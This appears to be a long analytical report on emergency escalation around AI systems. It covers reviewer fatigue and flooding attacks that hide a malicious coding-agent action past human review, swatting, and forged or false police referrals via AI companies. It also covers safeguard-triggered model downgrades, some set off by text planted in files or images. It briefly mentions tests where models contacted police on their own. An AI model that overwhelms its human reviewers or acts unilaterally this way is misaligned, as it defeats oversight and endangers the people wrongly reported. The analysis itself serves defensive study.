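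Turan then assigned a cost to each decision the guard could make.

| Turan's label | Cost if the guard lets the action run | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Letting all 125 actions run would incur a penalty of 52 × 5 + 31 × 50, or 1,810. Escalating them all would incur 42 + 31, or 73. Allowing even one action that should be blocked adds 49 to the penalty for escalating everything, more than the 42 the guard could save by correctly allowing every safe action. This helps explain why the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. To miss no dangerous actions, the guard had to escalate nearly every safe one.

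A better language model helped only a little. Averaged over the full range of settings, the guard should have escalated about 37% of the actions it let through when it used Anthropic's Haiku model, and 35% when it used the stronger Sonnet.

### Why escalating everything was not the safest policy

The cost table assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan dropped that assumption and gave the reviewer a reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, which depends on how many reviews, l, they have done:

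r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability falls. The slope is how much reliability they lose with each further review, and r_min is their lowest possible reliability. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. From the 65th review onwards, they catch only 20% of dangerous actions.

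Under this formula, escalating more actions means that the guard lets fewer dangerous ones through, but a tired reviewer approves more of them. In Turan's simulation, the safest policy escalated 64% to 72% of all actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
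| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Miss rates are very high even at the best escalation rate, partly because Turan chose hard cases. Capacity mattered at least as much as the escalation rate. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, moving from full escalation to the best rate cut misses from 57% to 42%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity while still escalating everything cut misses to 39%. An operator that can afford more reviewers may gain as much from hiring them as from adjusting the threshold.

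### Hiding one malicious action among routine ones

Turan imagined a flooding attack in which an attacker puts one malicious action after a long run of routine ones. He compared a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions with one that escalates 26%. He called the 26% policy load-aware, meaning that it accounts for reviewers' existing workload, but it does this through a higher fixed threshold and does not adjust to the length of the queue.

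Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and the attacker sends 50 routine actions. The 88% policy escalates 44 of them, so the malicious action is the 45th review. That is 20 reviews beyond capacity, which gives a miss risk of 20 × 0.02, or 40%. The 26% policy escalates 13, so the malicious action is the 14th review, which is within capacity, and the risk of missing it is zero.

The attacker can overcome the 26% policy by sending more routine actions.

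| Routine actions sent | Reviews before the malicious action, 88% policy | Miss risk | Reviews before the malicious action, 26% policy | Miss risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 40% | 13 | 0% |
| 100 | 88 | 80% | 26 | 4% |
| 150 | 132 | 80% | 39 | 30% |
| 250 | 220 | 80% | 65 | 80% |

The 88% policy starts to fail at about 28 routine actions and the 26% policy at about 100. At 250, the 26% policy is no better than the 88% policy. Escalating less therefore forces the attacker to send three to four times as many actions. This is a real obstacle if each action takes effort to produce, but a minor one if a program can write them.

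The zero in the table also depends on the guard escalating the malicious action. A guard that escalates fewer routine actions uses a higher threshold, and some malicious actions will score below it. An attacker who can write one of those can avoid review without tiring the reviewers first.

The 26% policy would probably do much worse against false emergencies, because its rate comes from the safe actions in Turan's dataset, many of which look harmless to the guard. An attacker flooding a crisis queue would write messages that sound like emergencies, and a working detector would escalate nearly all of them. If it escalated every one, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be full after 25 messages, whichever threshold the operator had chosen.

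A team is harder to overload than one person, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 20 reviewers receive 1,000 false emergencies within a few minutes and each takes a minute to check. The team will need 50 minutes to clear the queue, and a real emergency that arrives next will wait that long if they take cases in order. Whoever reviews it will be on their 51st case, and Turan's formula gives a 52% chance that they will miss it. If the false messages were near copies, reviewers could clear the queue much faster by dismissing many at once.

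### How far to trust the simulation

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real reviewers. If reliability falls with every review beyond capacity, a large enough flood is almost certain to succeed. The simulation can help estimate how much a flood of a given size might matter, but it can't show that people tire in this way. *Headroom*, the project's demonstration page, describes the results as modelling rather than a human study.

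The formula also treats a fresh reviewer as perfect. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers were that careless from the start, an attacker would gain little from a flood, because one malicious request would probably get through without it. Professional reviewers of emergencies will probably be more careful than those testers, but they will still miss some malicious requests.

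The model also assumes that l only increases, so the reviewer never recovers during a break or overnight. This makes it a better guide to a single shift than to a month of work. All of Turan's results rest on the same 125 coding actions, with labels he wrote himself, so they don't independently confirm one another. He acknowledges most of these limits and credits earlier researchers with the ideas of reviewer fatigue and flooding attacks.

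### Has anybody flooded an AI company's reviewers?

None of these sources documents an attacker flooding an AI company's reviewers. Huang and Zhu simulated industrial control rooms, Turan simulated a coding agent, and the Uber attacker targeted a contractor's login.

This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents producing more work than people can properly check, and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure. A deliberate flood could be just as hard to spot if the fake cases resembled ordinary false alarms, because reviewers would still be closing cases, perhaps faster than usual.

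Researchers have also done too little to test alert systems against people trying to defeat them, a gap that Ndichu and colleagues identified as persistent in their survey. A tool that ranks alerts might handle accidental false alarms well and still put deliberate ones at the top of the queue, because attackers wrote them to look urgent.

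## Can a false alarm be aimed at another person?

A flood of false alarms harms reviewers and people waiting for review, but a single one can harm a chosen person if it brings police to their home. This is called swatting, after SWAT teams, the heavily armed American police units that hoax callers try to summon. Callers have done it through emergency phone lines for years. OpenAI and Anthropic both report some users to the police, so someone might try the same thing through an AI company, though there seems to be no confirmed case.

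### Why hoax calls work

A dispatcher has to decide very quickly whether to send police somewhere they can't see, and the caller supplies nearly all the evidence. Even the phone number may be false. Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) reports a survey of emergency communications workers in which 549 of 766 respondents named faked caller ID as the main barrier to checking a call. Many hoaxers also use internet phone numbers that they can discard in seconds, so calling back proves little.

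*False alarm swatting calls and AI assisted scams*, a notice from the University of Washington's police, mentions threats against hundreds of schools and colleges in a single year. Police had to treat each threat as real until they established that it wasn't, because any delay in responding to a real one could lead to deaths.

The threshold rule for escalation supports this policy, even when the harm to the target counts in full. Let w be the cost of a wasted police response and h the expected harm to the person at the address, so that a false alarm costs w + h. If L is again the cost of a miss, the dispatcher should send police when the probability of a real emergency, p, satisfies

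p > (w + h) / (w + h + L)

Suppose that ignoring a real shooting is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a response. If the dispatcher disregards the harm a hoax could do to its target, they should send a response whenever the chance that the call is real is above about 0.1%. If the expected harm to the target is 19 times as bad as the wasted response, that threshold rises to 20/1,020, or about 2%. A dispatcher who was 95% sure that a call was a hoax should still send somebody, because the remaining 5% chance is above the threshold.

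A swatter doesn't need to be very convincing, because the officers who come to check the story are themselves the danger. By contrast, psychiatric staff can assess a patient whose story they doubt and then refuse the hospital bed, so the lie leads only to a review. The target of a swatting usually has no idea that anyone has reported anything until the police arrive. The Star's *US ‘swatting’ pranks stoke alarm in election year* (2024) describes how Rick Wilson, an American political strategist, heard pounding one night, went to his door in his underwear and found police with their guns drawn.

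Since the police will usually have to go, it makes sense to reduce the harm they might do when they arrive. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, says that when dispatchers doubt a call, it is often safest to send responders and tell them about the doubts. Officers who know a call may be a hoax can approach the house more cautiously. This lowers h without delaying help, but only if the dispatcher has noticed something suspicious.

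### How common swatting is, and what it costs

Swatting is common enough that most emergency call centres in the Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey had dealt with it in the previous year.

| Swatting incidents in the previous year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
| Unable to say | 60 |

Taking the lowest number in each range gives at least 1,821 incidents (473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11). The figure is rough because two respondents may have counted the same incident, and people who had experienced swatting may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered only one period, so it can't show whether swatting is increasing.

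Private homes are the most common target of swatting, often because of a gaming dispute or a personal grudge. Schools are also frequent targets. The Public Safety Threat Alliance counted more than 850 verified swatting calls to American schools in the 2023–24 school year. It also reported more than 50 incidents aimed at members of Congress during the 2024 election cycle.

A few callers may account for many of the incidents. NPR (2022), the American public radio network, traced calls from one internet phone number to 125 places in 19 states. Schools, police, fire departments and emergency dispatchers made up 92% of those places. Sometimes a call began only four seconds after the previous one ended. On the busiest days, the calls went to only two or three states, which suggests that somebody was working through a list.

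No single national system records these calls. In the survey, 598 respondents said they reported incidents to local investigators, but only 152 said they reported them to the FBI. A caller could therefore use the same number in several counties before anybody connected the calls. In February 2026, a caller told police that he had shot his wife. Deputies found nothing wrong at the address, which belonged to a games company employee who had been swatted before. The same phone number had also been used for a similar call to a police department in another state.

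Without a national record, there is no reliable total for deaths either. In the best-known case, in December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch after Tyler Barriss, a man in Los Angeles, falsely reported a killing and hostages at Finch's address. Finch had nothing to do with the online gaming quarrel that led to the call. Barriss later received a 20-year prison sentence for that call and other hoaxes. Such deaths appear to be rare compared with the number of calls, but each call sends armed officers who expect violence to people who don't know why they have come.

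The financial cost is also hard to calculate. NPR (2023) described a hoax at a school in Twin Falls, Idaho, where about 1,200 students hid in classrooms and bathrooms while police searched both floors three times. Besides the expense of the police response, those officers weren't available for other emergencies, and students and parents spent an hour believing there was a gunman in the school.

Ordering a hoax can be cheap. Vice reported in 2023 that a swatter known as Torswats was charging $75 to close a school and $50 for a call meant to get someone handcuffed and their house searched. Prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with making a threat of terrorism for allegedly ordering threats against Hempstead High School. Torswats was still publishing recordings of the calls at the time.

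Swatting was not a specific crime under US federal law in April 2024, according to Governing (2024), a magazine about state and local government. Prosecutors could still charge people under other laws, as the sentence for Barriss shows. But severe penalties don't deter someone who expects never to be identified, and nobody seems to have published the share of swatting calls that lead to a conviction.

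### Synthetic voices and recorded gunfire

Torswats used computer-generated voices in calls about schools, homes and businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*. Some of these calls led to lockdowns or armed police responses. Vice pointed out that synthetic voices probably let one person make many calls with little effort and hide their real voice.

In the survey of emergency call centres, 262 of the 766 respondents reported AI-generated voices, which they described as having a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. This is weak evidence of how common the voices are, because staff may miss the most realistic ones and mistake a strange-sounding person for a machine. Respondents could also report AI voices after only one such call in a year, so the result doesn't mean that a third of swatting calls used AI.

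The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers recorded background sounds far more dangerous than synthetic voices. Some callers play gunfire or screaming to overcome a dispatcher's doubts. Such sounds used to be good evidence because few hoaxers used them. If dispatchers heard gunfire in half of the calls about real shootings but in only 0.5% of hoaxes, hearing it would multiply the odds that a call is real by 100. If a quarter of hoaxes included gunfire, hearing it would only double the odds.

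Dispatchers could respond by giving less weight to background sounds, but that would make it harder to recognise a genuine call from someone hiding from a gunman. It would most harm callers who can't say much, because those sounds may be their best evidence.

A false report can also come from an honest caller, so a dispatcher can't rule one out by judging that the caller is sincere. In *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025), Axios described a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who received a call from her mother's number and heard a voice like her mother's in the background. She told an emergency dispatcher that someone was threatening her mother with a gun. Police tracked the phone and pulled over a car, then learned that it was an AI scam and there was no hostage.

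That case resembles an AI company's referral more closely than an ordinary swatting call does. The company would be honestly passing on something it had read. Police might reasonably trust the company more than an anonymous caller, even though the company could be repeating an anonymous user's lie.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported to police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to authorities in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. The company said they were helping to disrupt violent plots but, as Rijo pointed out, it didn't disclose which countries' authorities received them or how many concerned threats to specific people. It hasn't published an error rate either. For 200 referrals, an error rate of 1% would mean two people wrongly referred in three months, and a rate of 20% would mean 40.

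The two news reports that OpenAI linked to don't help much with that calculation, because a company can choose which cases to mention. One was about alleged cyberstalking in Florida, and the other was about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt. The authorities released him in August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his eight-year-old son.

Anthropic has not published a comparable total, but news organisations have reported at least two referrals. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the first, based on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that had obtained the police report. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and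 contacted San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September.

Anthropic called this its safeguards process "working as intended". Friday to Tuesday would be a very long wait if an attack were imminent. The published account doesn't show whether reviewers spent those days investigating or didn't see the messages until later.

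The second case was in Florida. Constantin (2026), in *You are never truly anonymous*, reported that on 26 September a woman allegedly told Claude she would carry out a shooting at the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. It passed her messages to human reviewers, who contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a diary.

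The reviewers could have faced a hard decision even if her explanation was true. People write in diaries about violence they never intend to commit, but a diary can also contain a real plan. The reviewers had only her messages, while deputies could question her in person. Constantin noted that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers in either case applied a sensible standard. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The policy doesn't specify how sure reviewers must be before they share it. Brinsa accepted that Anthropic had reason to act in both cases but objected that it had published no threshold and no account of who makes the decision. OpenAI has published more about how its reviews work.

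These cases show that typed words can bring police to someone's door through an AI company, but they are not swatting. In both Anthropic cases, the police were looking for the person who had written the messages, and neither person is reported to have denied writing them. In the Brazilian case, the lawyer reportedly objected that investigators received only the man's side of the chat, not that someone else had used the account.

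### What an impostor would have to fake

To turn a referral into swatting, someone would have to make a company believe that their victim was about to hurt people. They might pose as the victim, or write as themselves and accuse the victim. An accusation gives the company a named informant whom police can question, so posing as the victim is probably more worrying. The impostor would have to make the identity, the account's history and the intent to commit violence look real.

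| What has to look real | What a reviewer might check | Why the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether payment records, devices and locations fit the named person | Somebody who has taken over the victim's real account may inherit genuine details |
| Account history | Whether the threat fits earlier conversations | Real attackers also open new accounts, so a short history doesn't rule out danger |
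| Credible intent | Whether the details agree with one another and with known facts | The reviewer can't search a home or question the person |

Identity is probably the hardest part to fake with a new account. Police need a real person to visit, and a name typed into a chat is poor evidence of who is typing. A company that notices the name doesn't match the account's other details has good reason to pause. A stolen account is harder to judge because it belongs to the victim. The company would need to notice a recent change, such as an unfamiliar device, which a reviewer who saw only the conversation would miss.

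OpenAI's reviewers look at patterns over time as well as the flagged message, so a convincing false alarm takes longer to fake. A sudden threat from an account with no history should look less credible than one that follows weeks of apparent planning. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second account, so reviewers can't safely dismiss a threat just because the account is new.

Intent may be the easiest part to fake, because an impostor can write whatever a dangerous person would write. OpenAI's flexible referral criteria also leave an impostor with less to invent, because the threat needn't include a target, means or time. It does have to suggest violence towards other people, though. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that it was not then referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. While that policy applies, a fake suicide threat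 should not bring police through this route, although it might through an ordinary emergency call.

Human review helps most against crude fakes. Reviewers can take longer than a dispatcher, compare messages from different weeks and ask experts for advice. Even the four days between the threat and the referral in San Francisco would have been enough for a careful identity check. Delay also makes referrals less useful to a swatter who wants an immediate armed response, because police have more reason to send a detective first when the reported message is days old.

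Reviewers mostly try to distinguish serious threats from jokes, fiction and venting. That skill doesn't make them good at recognising an impostor, who deliberately writes something that looks serious. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations, of which ten are real threats, 989 are harmless and one is a fake written to look real. If they refer 90% of the real threats, 90% of such fakes and 1% of the harmless conversations, they can expect to make about 20 referrals, of which about 4.5% would be fakes.

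Suppose better training cuts mistaken referrals of harmless conversations to 0.1%. The expected number of referrals falls to about 11, which is much better for ordinary users. But the risk to the impostor's victim stays the same, and fakes now make up 8% of referrals. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any check that tests only how serious a threat sounds. Reducing the victim's risk requires a separate check on who wrote the threat.

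The published descriptions of these companies' reviews don't seem to mention such a check. The companies may well do one without publicising it, since explaining it in detail would help impostors. Police can also catch the impersonation after the referral by talking to the supposed suspect before treating them as dangerous. This is much easier if the company sends the full conversation and says how confident it is about the person's identity.

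### A cancelled alert that still brought police

A reviewer who discovers a mistake must also tell everyone who is already acting on it. In October 2025, an AI system that scans camera footage for guns mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and raised an alert about a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not immediately realise this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon.

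The reviewers recognised the false alarm, but the student still ended up facing armed police. Correct human review therefore isn't enough if the alert reaches people before the cancellation does. Nobody set off the alarm on purpose, so the case doesn't show how easy it would be to abuse such a system.

A police referral could be harder to cancel than a school alert because it may pass through more organisations. In the Brazilian case, information went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and presumably then to local police. If each of three organisations had a 90% chance of passing on a correction in time, it would have only a 73% chance of reaching the officers. Referrals usually move more slowly than school gun alerts, which leaves more time for a correction, but a slow correction could leave someone in jail.

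OpenAI could use the direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canadian police to send corrections as well as warnings. She described them as a way to get information to the police "expeditiously" when the company makes a referral. Faster referrals would help with real threats, but unless corrections also become faster, a mistaken referral is more likely to reach officers before anyone can stop it.

### Loukides's prediction of "AI swatting"

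Every known referral by OpenAI and Anthropic went through a system run by people. Mike Loukides wrote about a different possibility, "AI swatting," for the technology publisher O'Reilly. He was discussing tests in which Anthropic's models had tried to contact the police or take other action after a request that might be illegal. Any model that can send email or make phone calls could in principle do this, possibly without anyone reviewing the report first.

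Loukides believed that researchers had seen this behaviour only in experiments, and he offered AI swatting as a prediction. He expected lawmakers to require models to inform the police once people knew that they could. He compared this with his 1977 internship at Bell Labs, where a colleague found a way to count the money callers lost in pay phones when their calls failed. Their manager told everyone never to mention it, because regulators might require the company to install the equipment in every pay phone if they learned it was possible.

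The political reaction to Tumbler Ridge partly supports him. Canadian politicians responded to OpenAI's ability to report users by calling for such reporting to be required. But they mainly want to require it of companies, whose staff can still review a case, and not of models that would call the police themselves.

Loukides expected the victims to be mostly researchers testing a model's limits and curious people asking about dangerous subjects. Mistaken reports about such people are a serious risk, but they differ from swatting, in which somebody chooses the victim. His mention of prompt injection comes closer to swatting, because an outsider who could control what a model reads might also influence whom it reports.

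There appears to be no confirmed case of a person using an AI company's referral to send police to somebody else, or of a deployed model wrongly calling the police on its own. The first kind could be hard to recognise if it succeeded, because the victim would deny having made a threat, as a guilty person might, and the company would have a record that seemed to show otherwise. As long as companies don't publish how many referrals turn out to be mistaken, or why, outsiders would probably learn of such a case only from the victim, a court or a reporter.

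## Can an emergency claim change what a model is allowed to do?

An escalation can also change which subjects the model will discuss and which tools and data it can use. Some rules tighten these limits, so the model answers less fully or stops answering, while others loosen them and let the user get something the model would otherwise withhold.

Emergency rules that tighten a model's restrictions attract different abusers from rules that loosen them. Few people gain from a worse answer to their own question, so someone who sets off a tightening rule on purpose probably wants to deny service to somebody else. Someone who sets off a loosening rule usually wants the answer for themselves. Loosening by mistake can also be harder to undo, because a company can restore a paused account within minutes but can't take back a home address it has given out.

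### ChatGPT's limits after warning signs

OpenAI announced several stricter safety measures on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) confirms that the automatic chat endings and account pauses announced that day apply to all users, not only teenagers. OpenAI also bans accounts when it finds they have broken its rules on violent activity.

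The company did not define warning signs. Rijo noted that it also did not promise to publish how many chats ChatGPT ends, so outsiders may never learn how often these limits affect harmless people.

A novelist who spends a week on a murder scene might find ChatGPT less likely to answer an unrelated chemistry question. Somebody afraid of a violent partner may write about violence for hours, which a detector could misclassify as a fixation. If ChatGPT ended that chat, the person would lose a source of help while in danger. OpenAI could pause or ban a teenager's account because of what a friend typed while borrowing their phone. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, so a mistaken ban could also cause trouble at home.

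OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to become more cautious as signs of harm build up, including across separate conversations. This should help with people who spread a dangerous request over several chats, but one alarming message may also affect the answers a user gets in later conversations.

### Requests moved to a weaker model

Some companies have a different model answer when a request is flagged. The published cases involve dangerous subjects rather than emergency claims, but they show that text alone can change the response a user gets.

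When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reasonably considered this far better than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 could still help with a great deal. But a parent whose child had just swallowed a cleaning product would be asking about chemistry, and might get the weaker model when a mistake mattered most.

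Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 would weaken its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic made these downgrades visible and called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and was quicker to release.

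Anyone who designs an emergency rule must decide whether to notify the user when it is triggered. A notice lets an innocent user rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but it also lets an abuser know that the trigger worked.

OpenAI has used similar measures in Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide on a personal blog, described how Codex sent flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2. Repeated flags could move all of an account's requests to that model. One developer reported being flagged while reorganising their own program's user interface.

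According to a later OpenAI help page, a large number of potentially risky requests to some versions of GPT-5.6 could trigger extra checks on everything the account sent, even on unrelated subjects. The checks slowed answers and sometimes blocked them. OpenAI said the checks were temporary, though further flags could extend them. It also said that a notice about the checks did not mean the user had broken its rules.

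### How many of the flags are wrong?

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on wrongful flags.

An average also hides which users are affected. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifier flagged only those, the average flag rate would be just 3%, but biologists would get nothing from the new model. Some outside tests came close to this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions, and that Vals AI met refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

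Many of the wrongful flags were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that makes it harder to get a harmful request past them. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

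In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless questions through. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both good and bad uses. If it caught every such request that the old classifier had, at least about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary.

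Retraining can therefore remove a large share of false positives, at least when the original setting was very cautious. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 also has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more easily than those of Claude Opus 5.

### Shutting out somebody else

To use one of these measures against someone else, an abuser has to get flagged text into that person's account, conversation or organisation. A flatmate or colleague who shares the account could do this easily, and the owner might not know why the answers had become slower or worse.

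Businesses that build products on another company's model face a larger risk. OpenAI warns that it may temporarily withdraw certain models from a whole organisation if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold and the organisation has not given each user a separate identifier. In an app with 10,000 customers, one customer's activity could therefore make the other 9,999 lose access to those models. If the business provides identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings.

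Some abusers may not need an account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can switch the conversation to a weaker model. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, and the same text can trigger the safeguard again. Users can edit their own messages, but they may not know which line of a long document triggered it. Images can also be used this way, since *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes researchers who altered harmless images so that a safeguard flagged them.

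### When does the truth of a claim matter?

Many people in a real emergency need only information that is safe to give anyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, lists preventing serious harm to users or others as one of three goals. Explaining what to do about a suspected poisoning serves that goal even if the user is lying, because first aid advice is safe to share. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and cautiously answer the rest where it safely can. ChatGPT could then tell someone who asks about a dangerous gas how to escape it, but not how to make it.

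Other rules make no exception for emergency claims. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking. A user who says they need the details to stop an attack should therefore get the same answer as anyone else.

The claim matters most for requests between these extremes. The threshold rule for escalation works here too, with different harms. If S is the harm that granting the request would prevent in a real emergency, and M is the harm it would do if the claim is false, the model should grant the request when the probability of a real emergency, p, satisfies

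p > M / (M + S)

Suppose someone tells an AI agent with access to a company's customer records that their sister has taken an overdose at home, and asks for her address. The agent can't tell whether the person is a frightened relative or a violent former partner. The table compares this request with two others, using invented numbers for the harms.

| Request | S | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
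| First aid for a poisoning | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The sister's address, if only the user can reach her | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| The sister's address, if an ambulance service can get it directly | 10 | 500 | 98% |
| Instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The model hardly needs to believe the user to give first aid advice, but no typed claim could be convincing enough to justify helping with the weapon. Whether the model should share the address depends heavily on whether there is another way to help, because S includes only the harm that giving the address to this user would prevent.

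Access to tools and data needs stricter rules than safety information does. First-aid advice is useful to anyone, but giving out an address exposes a particular person to whoever asked for it. An agent with tools can also transfer money or unlock a door before anyone has checked the emergency claim.

Once an exception is known, people will also lie to use it, which lowers p. If 100 people a month ask for an address in a real emergency and 300 falsely claim one, only 25% of the claims are real, below the 33% threshold.

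Someone who lies about an emergency can also try again with a different story. If each false story had an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Urgent framing can also affect whether a model complies with a request.

### Break-glass access to hospital records

Hospitals also have to handle emergency claims for access to private data. "Break-glass" access lets someone open a patient record they couldn't normally see. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need to check for allergies before an administrator could approve the request.

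People who use emergency access to open a health record usually have to account for it. The American Medical Association's *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* describes systems that require outside users to document a clinical reason before they can open the record. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access FAQs* (2024), which sets out the rules of an American network for sharing health records, says that staff should record the emergency in the patient's file and that a nurse must also record which practitioner authorised the access. The network audits every use. Within ten days, the organisation has to tell the patient what happened and how to request a log. This notice is a useful check because the patient may know that there was no emergency.

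An audit comes too late to keep the record private, so it mainly works by deterring people. Suppose that a false claim is worth G to the person who makes it, that an audit exposes it with probability a, and that the penalty is F. Lying is then a bad bet when

aF > G

A hospital employee could lose their job for looking up a neighbour's illness out of curiosity, so even a 10% chance of being caught may deter them. Someone with a free chatbot account has much less to lose, so the same audit would deter them far less, even if it caught every lie.

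Audits also take time. If staff used break-glass access 2,000 times a month and each audit took ten minutes, the audits would take about 333 hours a month. Auditors might begin to skim, as other reviewers do when they get too many alarms. The AMA recommends that health systems stop placing break-glass restrictions on all employees' patient records and keep them only for employees who ask. Auditors would then probably have fewer routine uses to check.

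Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC, assessed how 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies used the emergency access function of the national My Health Record system, including whether they took reasonable steps to protect personal information. But a count of emergency uses can't show how many were abusive, because a high number might mean that staff are prying or that the ordinary rules are too strict for staff to treat patients without an override.

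### Forged emergency requests to technology companies

Emergency requests to technology companies provide clearer evidence of deliberate abuse. Police normally need a subpoena or a search warrant to get a customer's data, but companies can answer an emergency request without a court order.

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customer information, including addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, to hackers posing as police, according to Axios' *Apple, Meta gave info to hackers who forged legal request* (2022), which cites a Bloomberg investigation. Snap received a similar forged request. Discord told Bloomberg that it had fulfilled one too, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*.

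One of Bloomberg's sources said the hackers may have found genuine requests in police email systems they had broken into, and copied the format. A real police address and a familiar layout were therefore poor evidence that a request was genuine.

Apple received 1,162 emergency requests from 29 countries in the second half of 2020, according to NewsNation's *Apple, Meta turned over user data to hackers*, so its staff can't be expected to recognise every police force that writes to them. Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022) quotes Apple's guidelines as saying the company may contact the requesting officer's supervisor. A call could expose a forgery, but only if somebody makes it and uses a phone number that didn't come from the request.

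AI companies hold data that may be even more sensitive, because people tell chatbots things they might not put in an email. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) normally requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses the content of a user's chats to American authorities. In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose user data without one, but only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm.

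The request has to include the official's name and contact details, describe the emergency, specify the data, and explain how the data would help and why there isn't time for the usual legal process. These requirements should stop lazy requests and help staff limit what they release. But a skilled impostor could supply all of this, as swatters do when a dispatcher asks for details.

OpenAI also requires officials to use a dedicated online portal. This should be safer than accepting requests by email if the portal properly verifies its users, but the policy doesn't explain how it does that. If verification relied mainly on a police email address, someone who had hacked a police account might still be able to submit a fake request.

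A forged emergency request could also remove one of the victim's protections. OpenAI usually tells users about a government request before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids telling them, but it may withhold the notice in an emergency if giving it could be dangerous. This exception makes sense when the user is about to attack somebody, but when the request is fake, it means the person most likely to object may not find out before the data is disclosed.

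### When refusing could cost a life

A company could avoid all these frauds by never letting an emergency claim widen anyone's permissions. Under that rule, Apple and Meta would not have released the data in 2021, but they would also have had to refuse genuine emergency requests until a court approved them.

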